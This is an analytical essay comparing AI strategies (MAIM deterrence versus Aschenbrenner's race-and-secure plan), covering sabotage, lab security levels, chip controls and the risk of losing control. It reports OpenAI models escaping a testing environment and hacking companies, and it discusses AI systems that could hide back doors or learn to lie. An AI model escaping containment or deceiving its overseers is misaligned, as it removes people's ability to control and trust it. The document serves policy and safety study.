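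In both the exercises and the model, the two countries sabotage each other but neither is deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja would call this unstructured preemption, which they want MAIM to replace. Such preemption might still slow AI down, which is part of what they hope for, but through continual attacks between nuclear powers and without the restraint that makes their proposal attractive.

Rehman and his co-authors argue that even a believable threat may fail to deter a government. It ends up without superintelligence whether it gives up its project or a rival disables it, but continuing gives it a chance of success and risks only some money. Abecassis agrees that delay alone is a weak penalty when the prize might be world domination. He thinks rivals would have to threaten targets outside AI to deter a committed government, which would turn MAIM into a more dangerous system of punishment.

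Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A government threatened with sabotage would have to pay for protection, and if its rivals mainly threatened recursions, it may choose a slower and less risky method. These are real benefits, but they fall short of the promised standoff in which "no power dares attempt" to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue once it expected a robust response. That expectation depends partly on the higher rungs of the escalation ladder, so Abecassis's warning about punishment still applies.

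Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American AI system, or merely claim to have done so, and that this sabotage wouldn't need to delay anything. American commanders might then be afraid to trust that system with weapons, which are the main way superintelligence would let one country dominate another. The bluff would work only until the Americans found a reliable way to check their own models.

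### Whether a government would risk war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM is that a rival's threats could deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who wanted to hack an American AI project would have to consider that. They might prefer an uncertain danger of American domination in a few years to a nuclear war now.

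Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat to show that a vague red line can work, because nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But a threat strong enough to protect the grid might also protect the datacenters that the grid supplies, so the example undermines their view that a rival would dare to cross an American red line.

A missile strike would be more dangerous still. Delaney notes that if China fired one of its long-range missiles, the DF-41 or DF-5B, at the United States, Americans apparently would have no way to recognize it as non-nuclear. An American president would have only minutes to decide whether a missile heading for a datacenter in Texas was the start of a nuclear attack. China might therefore have few options between cyberattacks or hired saboteurs and a strike that could end in catastrophe.

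The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was developing its first nuclear bomb. Officials under President Kennedy discussed ways to stop the program, and in 1963 they sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but Moscow showed no interest. Although the Americans had seen the danger coming for years, they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, so a strike would have been far safer than an attack on an AI project in a nuclear-armed country. A defender of MAIM could answer that a few Chinese bombs left America's own deterrent intact, while superintelligence might not. That would give leaders a stronger motive to attack, but they would be acting on a forecast about a technology nobody had seen, whereas the Americans of 1964 knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

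Governments have been more willing to sabotage weaker enemies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. They add that sabotage has typically taken place in wartime, and that destroying datacenters would be a dramatic step beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China. None of the three targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to its attackers'. These cases make covert interference believable, especially cyberattacks, but give little reason to expect open attacks between great powers.

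Hendrycks and Khoja do much to answer the objection that states would lack the will to begin sabotage. Spy agencies and cyber commands already have orders to penetrate their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they don't need a new theory of AI to start. The RAND critics had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes the pursuit of total dominance. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became thinkable only after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and superintelligence might reach its decisive stage without any such demonstration.

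Delaney assigns a rough probability to each step of the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, and he acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so the steps are not independent.

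One reader of his review put the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95 percent but the chance of direct strikes at perhaps 20 percent. Another thought even Delaney's first figure was too high. This reader thought senior Communist Party officials would find the idea of losing their country to a foreign AI too outlandish to risk a war over, and that Chinese technology executives could always assure them that China was only a little way behind. The two readers disagree about Beijing's fears, but neither expects it to escalate far. If they are right, the threat of more severe attacks adds little to deterrence, because American leaders could also guess that China wouldn't carry them out.

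Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects them and conceals their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think such behavior would justify other states in considering "sober next steps", but they don't explain why Chinese leaders would take those steps against a country that had promised to answer with nuclear weapons. American politics might favor this approach, since a president who slowed AI down under a Chinese threat would face accusations of giving in to blackmail.

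### Striking on a false alarm

To illustrate the danger of error, AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China orders a large number of advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service. American officials mistake this for a rush toward superintelligence and begin their sabotage. China retaliates against what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

Even good intelligence would produce many such mistakes if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags nine out of ten of these but also wrongly flags one ordinary project in 20. Out of 1,000 projects, the agency would flag 18 of the 20 bids and 49 of the 980 ordinary projects, so almost three quarters of its alarms would be false. A government might still act on an alarm that was probably false if it believed that ignoring a true one would mean permanent subjection.

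Its rival would know this, which makes matters worse. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other thinks it is close to superintelligence and is about to attack, and considers attacking first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that both sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that waits for proof may lose the ability to act. Rehman and colleagues add that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack, which gives every government another reason to attack early.

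Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility would plausibly push states toward "early or miscalculated escalation", and that escalation is unavoidable between rational states without cooperative measures. They claim that rivals would be just as frightened if nobody had ever proposed MAIM, and would then attack with less warning and no shared idea of what a limited attack looks like. The escalation ladder helps with false alarms, because if American officials are wrong about the Chinese chips, they can recover from an extra round of spying or a demand for an explanation much more easily than from a missile strike. The ladder helps least when a recursion appears to be moving fast, since a government with only weeks to act can't try each step in turn.

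The comparison with a world without MAIM also depends on what governments would otherwise believe. A RAND study of preventive attack, reported in the newsletter Import AI, found the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM can deter only if rival governments hold much the same beliefs. So teaching officials these ideas might make both their threats more believable and their attacks more likely. For the same reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are open to carefully designed deterrence, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing.

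Hendrycks and Khoja think that officials will learn the stakes anyway and that Chinese analysts are as alert to them as American ones. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign of this in either government's behavior. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and they expected no sudden moment of defeat. If these views last, preventive attack may be less likely than the RAND critics feared, but MAIM would deter little because hardly anyone would expect sabotage on the scale it needs.

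### Protecting AI projects instead

The RAND authors draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and harden its own projects, keep pace in AI, and prepare its society for smaller dangers such as AI-assisted terrorism. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) likewise proposes to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

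The disagreement is about whether an AI project is more like a missile submarine or a missile shield. Protecting a submarine, which its owner needs for security, calms both sides because neither is tempted by an easy target, but protecting a shield makes a rival more afraid because the shield could make the rival's weapons useless. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and so to disarm nobody, and his advice is sensible if that is right. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that recursive AI self-improvement could produce weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. A Chinese leader who shared their expectation would not be reassured by an American promise not to attack Chinese datacenters, because the danger would come from American datacenters.

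The speed of AI progress in 2026 counts somewhat against Mazarr's forecast of a long transition. But the best American and Chinese models were still only months apart, as he would expect if no country were about to leap ahead. His strategy fails badly if a leap comes, because both countries would by then have made their projects much harder to stop. MAIM does worse if no leap comes, because it would have prepared two nuclear powers to attack each other over a danger that didn't exist.

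### What stability would require

Barnett and Scher call their version of MAIM the "Threat of Sabotage" and take no firm view on how likely or stable it would be. They reduce its stability to three factors: how well states can see one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If *d* is the time it takes to detect a breakout, *r* the time to decide on a response and disable the project, and *b* the breakout time, the standoff is stable only while

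*d* + *r* < *b*.

If American spies needed three months to recognize a Chinese recursion and their government needed another two to disable it, the United States could stop a six-month recursion with a month to spare, but a four-month recursion would finish first. Better monitoring shortens the detection time (*d*), and preparing attacks in advance shortens the response time (*r*). Countries could lengthen the recursion itself (*b*) by dismantling datacenters or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

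Lengthening the breakout time becomes harder once AI can do research by itself. A country might then need few chips to advance quickly, and Barnett and Scher think governments might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Proving to a rival that no copy remained would be difficult. They also ask whether repeated sabotage would keep working, since the victim learns from each attack to close a gap in its defenses. Security also has to stay within a narrow range that keeps out terrorists but not rival governments.

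They rate the danger of war under MAIM as high, the same as for an American national project to reach superintelligence first. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for the national project. In their judgment, then, MAIM's main benefit is that it slows AI down. They also warn that two countries that no longer threatened each other might still race to superintelligence for the money. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, and note that a sabotage regime with enough monitoring and few enough chips would come to resemble one.

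By these measures, MAIM looks strongest if a recursion would take many months and need a few vast datacenters, because spies could then find it and hackers could disable it without a missile strike. Both governments would also need to take superintelligence seriously and to have discussed their limits beforehand. Delaney adds that the United States is more likely to give way if China restrains its own AI as well, because an attacker that keeps racing will seem to want only to win. In late 2026 the physical conditions were more favorable to MAIM than the political ones. The largest datacenters were easy to find, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Chinese policy showed few signs that the government expected superintelligence soon.

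The threat of sabotage looks weakest once a recursion can run on a small number of hidden chips or finish within weeks. The reader of Delaney's review who thought low-level sabotage almost certain calculated how soon a small number of chips might be enough. If training becomes about three times more efficient every year, a model that costs a billion dollars to train would cost only $4 million five years later, and a government could build one at a secret site. AI that writes and checks software could also fix the security flaws that hackers rely on and replace the employees whom spies recruit. China would then have to choose between open strikes and a faster program of its own. The reader expected it to choose the faster program. In that case, the reader thought, sabotage would delay superintelligence by a few years at most, and both countries would then race toward it in secret.

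## Protecting secrets, datacenters and chips

The two strategies require opposite approaches to guarding an AI laboratory. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories secured against foreign spies, because a lead gives time for safety work only if rivals can't steal it. MAIM works only while rivals can see into a project and disable it, so under that strategy a laboratory that kept out every foreign agent would make war more likely.

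### How much security each side wants

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for protecting model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let developers get more out of the same chips or build new kinds of models. He considered the secrets more urgent in 2024 because the weights of that year's models would soon be obsolete, while researchers were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that the laboratories did almost no background checks.

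He wants security like that of a nuclear weapons program. Datacenters would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The same rules would cover the datacenters that serve customers, because they also hold the weights and could run automated researchers during an intelligence explosion. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights from a private company even if the company did its best to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent.

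In Aschenbrenner's historical example, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, had nothing to check it against, and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. The German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner says this doomed it. But Fermi only had to withhold his results, which is much easier than keeping out a determined intelligence service.

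Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard. They want laboratories to keep out well-funded terrorist groups and to stop employees from releasing the weights out of a belief that everyone should have powerful AI or that AI systems should be free. Companies would give access only to people who need it, use multifactor authentication and close the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would let companies check job applicants more thoroughly and share what they know about hackers' methods.

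The same paper calls security against a superpower "implausible". Achieving it could take years of extreme focus, during which the country would fall behind in AI. Laboratories would lose their Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many of the remaining staff would struggle to get a security clearance. Those who got one would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues add that these measures would raise the risk of escalation, because rivals would see a country preparing to build superintelligence where nobody could interfere.

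The two texts also differ on which security failure would be worst. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. His critics think a public leak may be far worse than theft by a superpower, because nobody can recall weights from the internet and terrorists are much more likely than Beijing to make a biological weapon with them. Someone who agrees with the critics can accept moderate security, but that is harder for someone who expects a few months' lead to decide who dominates the world.

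Aschenbrenner admits that strict security would slow research, but he would rather have American laboratories move at, for example, 90 percent of their speed than lose their whole advantage to theft. That makes sense with a two-year lead, but there is less margin with the lead of a few months that the United States had in late 2026. If China advances at full speed, a 10 percent slowdown uses up a three-month lead in 30 months, and a 30 percent slowdown does so in ten. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would slow research "a lot", including research on safety, so the lead might disappear even if nobody stole anything.

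### Fortified datacenters and the ABM Treaty

A state that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence might put its datacenters underground, since nobody can currently defend a surface building against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. The site would be very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A rival could still recruit insiders, hack the system or sabotage the site before it opened.

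The money is less of an obstacle than it seemed in early 2025, because the largest American technology companies were spending comparable sums by 2026. The delay is harder to overcome, because a government that expects a short race can't wait several extra years for its main datacenter.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified datacenters to the missile shields that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted so that neither superpower would be tempted to strike first. Governments would likewise formally agree not to fortify their AI projects. They warn that even a rumor of fortification could frighten a rival.

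Building underground can greatly weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a project that cost 1 and had a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage was worth starting only if success would be worth more than 10. If an underground site doubles the cost but raises the chance of survival to one half, success need only be worth more than 4. Rivals would also see the years of digging before the site was safe, so they would know how long they had left to attack it.

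The analogy fits bunkers better than it fits laboratory security. Satellites could find missile defense sites or a huge excavation, but they can't show whether a company has vetted its staff. A missile shield protects against other countries' missiles, while a laboratory's security also keeps out the criminals and terrorists whom both sides of this debate want to stop. The ABM Treaty ended over a similar difficulty when the United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states.

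Preventing theft also doesn't prevent every kind of attack. A missile strike on a power plant could still shut down a datacenter whose weights were safe from spies. In principle, a country could therefore have the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants and remain vulnerable enough for MAIM. But isolating a network from outside connections also blocks most cyberattacks, and strict vetting makes covert sabotage harder. A frightened rival would have fewer options short of missiles and less information about whether it needed to use them.

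### RAND's five levels and the laboratories in 2026

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave these arguments a common scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably keep out. The report drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level requires |
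|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
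| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security close to SL3, while Aschenbrenner wants SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible" in 2024. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states if they made a theft their priority. If the second group is right, Aschenbrenner's strategy can't protect the lead it depends on.

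SL4 might give each side part of what it wants. Top intelligence agencies can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and an SL4 laboratory would probably stop most of them. A government that considered an AI project an emergency could still get in by making the operation a top priority. But an intruder who can sabotage a model can often copy it too, and the emergency would come when the weights were most valuable.

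Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identify 44 ways to steal or leak such secrets, some as simple as a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal people. The main defense is to divide the work so that nobody knows everything. At the highest security level, researchers could work on only one of the most sensitive projects, would need permission to travel and might live on site.

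Aschenbrenner thinks this is feasible because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. It would also answer part of the objection about foreign researchers, since a company could keep most of them away from the most sensitive work. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes strict separation especially hard. They treat the highest security levels as a costly option that takes years to prepare and may need government help. This supports *Superintelligence Strategy*'s warnings about cost more than its claim that such security is implausible.

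In 2026 laboratories were still well short of SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already meet the lower levels for protecting algorithms, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for AI datacenters, appeared only in May. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible for American laboratories within three years. If AI can do most AI research before then, the laboratories will face the choice Aschenbrenner predicted, either to press ahead and let China steal the result or to wait for better security and risk losing their lead.

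In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of secrets about Google's AI chips and infrastructure to benefit companies linked to the Chinese state. According to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, the FBI called it the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. According to the indictment quoted in *Situational Awareness*, Ding pasted Google's files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks that Google probably had the best security of any AI laboratory, and that it caught Ding only because Ding later made other mistakes, such as promptly founding a startup in China.

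Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, so the case shows how weak Google's defenses were then but is little evidence of how strong they are in 2026. The lack of other public cases is not reassuring, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). An isolated network helps against both foreign spies and escaping models, so a laboratory that distrusts its own models has a reason to tighten its security even if it has no interest in beating China. MAIM's supporters would find that reason hard to oppose, although an isolated network would also shut out foreign observers.

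### Whether AI helps intruders or guards

An AI system that finds a flaw in software can help an intruder exploit it or help the owner fix it. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* recounted that, soon after that warning, escaped OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face then used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened.

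If AI helps intruders more than defenders, Aschenbrenner's plan becomes harder to carry out, because laboratories would have to rely on isolated networks, guards and vetted staff, the slowest and most expensive parts of his program. MAIM would become easier to carry out, because a rival could disable a project by hacking and would have less need for missiles. But weaker states and terrorists could break in too, and the strategy also depends on keeping dangerous models away from them.

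If defenders gain more than attackers, a lead would be more secure, but rivals would lose their easiest ways to watch and disrupt a project. They could still recruit employees, since fixing software doesn't stop a researcher from taking a bribe. If recruitment also failed, an open attack would look more tempting, so the security Aschenbrenner proposes would increase the danger of war if it succeeded.

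The answer could also differ by target. AI companies can update their software quickly, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep a strong advantage against critical infrastructure such as power grids. A rival might therefore be unable to steal the weights but still be able to cut off a datacenter's electricity. This would suit both strategies better than a clear advantage for either attackers or defenders across all targets. The leader would keep its secrets, and rivals could stop it without missiles, although they would have to act with less information.

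The leading laboratory also has an advantage, though perhaps a brief one, because it can use a new model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has an equally good model. In June 2026 a Chinese company released GLM-5.2, which Axios reported could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. A few months' lead may be enough time to repair a company's software, but not to rebuild its datacenters or replace the equipment in a power plant.

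### Two reasons to control chips

Aschenbrenner supports controls on chip exports because they hold China back, but he thinks secrecy matters more. *Situational Awareness* estimates that the controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks American laboratories were meanwhile leaking algorithms worth just as much. Later figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the comparison plausible. They report that better algorithms roughly tripled what developers could do with the same computing power each year between 2012 and 2023, so stealing one year's improvements could cancel the effect of the controls.

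By 2026 the American advantage lay more in chips than in algorithms, which made export controls on chips more important to a strategy of winning. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to export controls that both American parties supported. Having fewer chips would also limit what China could do with stolen model weights. If China stole an automated researcher, it could run fewer copies than the Americans could, so the theft would narrow the American lead without necessarily ending it.

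Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to know where the chips are. Under their plan, a seller would apply for a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit datacenters to check the chips against the records, and would confirm that chips reported as worn out were no longer in use. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring the delay of signals from several known places, and it could shut itself down in the wrong country. Other chips might need regular electronic permission to keep running, or connect only to an approved group of chips.

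The authors hope China will guard its own chips in the same way, and they point to the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. But in their own smuggling example, a company in Singapore buys chips legally and secretly sends them to China. A tracking system that enforces American export law would therefore deny chips to China as well as to terrorists. Chinese leaders would also have to consider that if chips can shut themselves down abroad, an American company or the American government could use that feature to turn off Chinese datacenters.

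Controls on chips are also weaker against terrorists than the comparison with uranium suggests. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but running a stolen one is cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that processing a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. A small group that wants advice on making a virus would not need the huge datacenters that a state would need to run millions of AI researchers. Protecting laboratories' weights and keeping dangerous models from being published matter more against such a group than controlling chips. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, and American security measures cannot stop a Chinese company from giving a model away. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of AI systems with an expert virologist's skills.

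American policy in late 2026 was closer to Aschenbrenner's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to foreign datacenters that rent out significant computing power to Chinese companies or to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. The stated aim is to undermine their ability to train advanced models on American chips. Direct shipments to China also need a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had increased concern that Chinese companies could rent its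 chips in Southeast Asia.

Officials extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they saw a higher risk of buyers there passing chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of Biden-era chip controls that the government had never enforced. The bureau calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, but it uses the phrase for advanced AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the government was planning for superintelligence.

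Some of the new requirements would also help with tracking. Datacenters and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. They also need to know what the customers use the chips for, because the remote-access license does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Supporters of MAIM want governments to have this kind of information. Denying chips to China has a less certain effect on MAIM. It slows one possible bid for superintelligence, but it also gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear that the United States will get there first. And it encourages Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose chips American inspectors would find much harder to track.

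## How the risk of losing control decides the choice

Export controls and guarded laboratories can affect which country builds superintelligence first, but the winner would still have to control it. There is a strong case for racing if the winner's researchers could probably do that, but if they probably couldn't, a government has reason to stay out of the race. However, a rival racing alone could lose control too, which weakens that reason.

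### A solvable problem or a "wicked" one

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on controlling superhuman systems, Aschenbrenner explains why he expects the main control method of 2024 to fail. In this method, people rate a model's behavior, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. This works only if people can tell good behavior from bad. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, nobody can say whether it has hidden a back door. He worries most about systems that learn by trial and error over long tasks. A system trained this way to make money may learn to lie and commit fraud because they work.

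Aschenbrenner's plan has two stages. Researchers would first learn to control systems somewhat smarter than themselves. They would use AI assistants to point out suspicious lines of code and other tools to check inside a model for signs of lying. They would also rely on a model's tendency to carry good behavior over from easy tasks to hard ones. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI tested the last idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, which closed part of the performance gap between them. In the second stage, once developers trusted these systems, they would put millions of copies to work on controlling the next generation. Aschenbrenner calls this "muddling through", and admits in a footnote that, given the stakes, it is "in some sense a terrible plan".

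He still considers himself an optimist, and he gives no probability of failure in the chapter. He writes that misaligned superintelligence, which doesn't do what its developers intend, is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He is more afraid of new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars, and dictators who might rule for billions of years. Someone with those priorities will accept some risk of losing control to keep superintelligence away from a dictator.

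Hendrycks and colleagues call controlling an intelligence recursion a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended problem with unclear requirements, in which each attempted solution may create new difficulties. Getting one present-day model to follow instructions is a tame problem by comparison, because researchers can run experiments and see whether they have succeeded. In a recursion, they would have to steer a changing population of AI researchers. The paper compares this to keeping a large institution true to its mission. Well-meaning people in a large organization can together cause harm that none intended, and so might AI systems that behave well individually.

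*Superintelligence Strategy* and Aschenbrenner both predict that automated research would fit about a decade of AI progress into a year. The paper describes 10,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human pace, while Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of them. He counts a decade of algorithmic progress as at least a 100,000-fold gain. At ten times the ordinary pace, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety test as it ordinarily would in two and a half years. Unless development stopped for the test, the laboratory would have replaced the tested model long before it had the results.

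Aschenbrenner would therefore stop, or move most of a laboratory's chips to safety research, until developers were very confident in the next step. His critics doubt that time alone would produce that confidence, because researchers can't repeatedly test a recursion's later stages at large scale without risking the disaster they want to prevent, and they may get only one chance. But the critics predict that people would lose control of a recursion at full speed, and are less pessimistic about a slow, supervised one.

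The two sides also recommend similar engineering. Both would cut the datacenter off from outside networks, limit what the AI systems know or can do, and use some AI systems to watch others. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need as much computing power for monitoring as for the systems they monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues add thorough human review, which would slow research to human speed. The two sides disagree about whether a country in a race would accept these burdens. Aschenbrenner expects a long lead to let it do so, but he wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to give up anything important for safety, which fits his critics' forecast better than his plan.

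The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The escape of two OpenAI models in July showed that isolation, which both texts recommend, could fail to contain systems well short of superintelligence. But OpenAI discovered and disclosed the escape, and Aschenbrenner had hoped that developers would learn from failures while the harm was still tolerable. The incident is weak evidence about systems much smarter than their supervisors, which both sides expect to fail in new ways.

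### Compton's limit

During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near this limit with AI. They fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

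The danger grows if several countries start a recursion. If two countries each have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one loses control is 19 percent. With five countries it is 41 percent.

Compton could set such a strict limit because physicists knew how to calculate the chance of igniting the air. AI developers, however, train a model for months and then examine it to find out what it can do. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of losing control of a recursion is 5 percent or 50, let alone show that it is below three in a million. A government that adopted Compton's limit would in practice have to forbid recursions until researchers understood AI far better.

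The limit also implies a judgment about how bad catastrophe is. A government might have to choose between submitting to a rival and taking a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. If it refuses any risk of catastrophe above three in a million, it treats the loss from catastrophe as about 333,000 times the gain from victory, with both measured against submission. If it accepts a 10 percent risk, it treats the loss as at most nine times the gain.

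### When racing pays

None of these authors calculates when the danger of losing control outweighs the danger of losing the race. The invented values below illustrate what the answer depends on. A government values winning at 1, a rival's dominance at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than the rival's dominance. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is *p*, and if they avoid it, each has an even chance of winning. If only the rival races, the probability of catastrophe is *q*, and if the rival avoids it, the rival dominates.

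Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)/2 − *pC* on average, and holding back is worth −*qC*. So racing pays if

(1 − *p*)/2 > (*p* − *q*)*C*.

The left side is what the country can hope to gain by racing, and the right side is the harm it can expect from the added danger.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both countries race (*p*) and 10 percent if only the rival does. The left side is then 0.4 and the right side is 0.1*C*, so racing is the better choice if *C* is below 4. If *p* is 50 percent instead, the left side falls to 0.25 and the right side rises to 0.4*C*, so racing is better only if *C* is below 0.625. A government that considered catastrophe twice as far below domination as victory is above it (*C* = 2) would race in the first case and hold back in the second.

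Whether to race depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, so even a government that is pessimistic about control may have reason to race. If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 45 percent, racing is the better choice whenever *C* is below 5. A government with these estimates thinks the rival may well destroy everyone anyway, and it has slightly more reason to race than the optimist in the first example. If racing adds no danger, it is the better choice however bad catastrophe is.

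Aschenbrenner expects China to take fewer precautions than the United States. If so, an American effort could even reduce the risk of losing control by making it more likely that the more careful country wins. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make both countries careless, which would put *p* well above *q*. The two sides could therefore agree on how hard superintelligence is to control and still disagree about racing.

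### What the illustration leaves out

A country with a long lead has a better than even chance of winning. Suppose the chance is 90 percent, with *p* at 20 percent and *q* at 10. Racing is then the better choice if *C* is below 7.2, up from 4. But Aschenbrenner's main argument is that the leader can also slow down when its systems look unsafe. If this cuts *p* to 12 percent, racing is better for any *C* up to almost 40. Most of a lead's value therefore comes from being able to slow down for safety, and a government that won't do so loses that part. In late 2026 the American lead was only a few months, so a cut to 12 percent would have been hard to count on.

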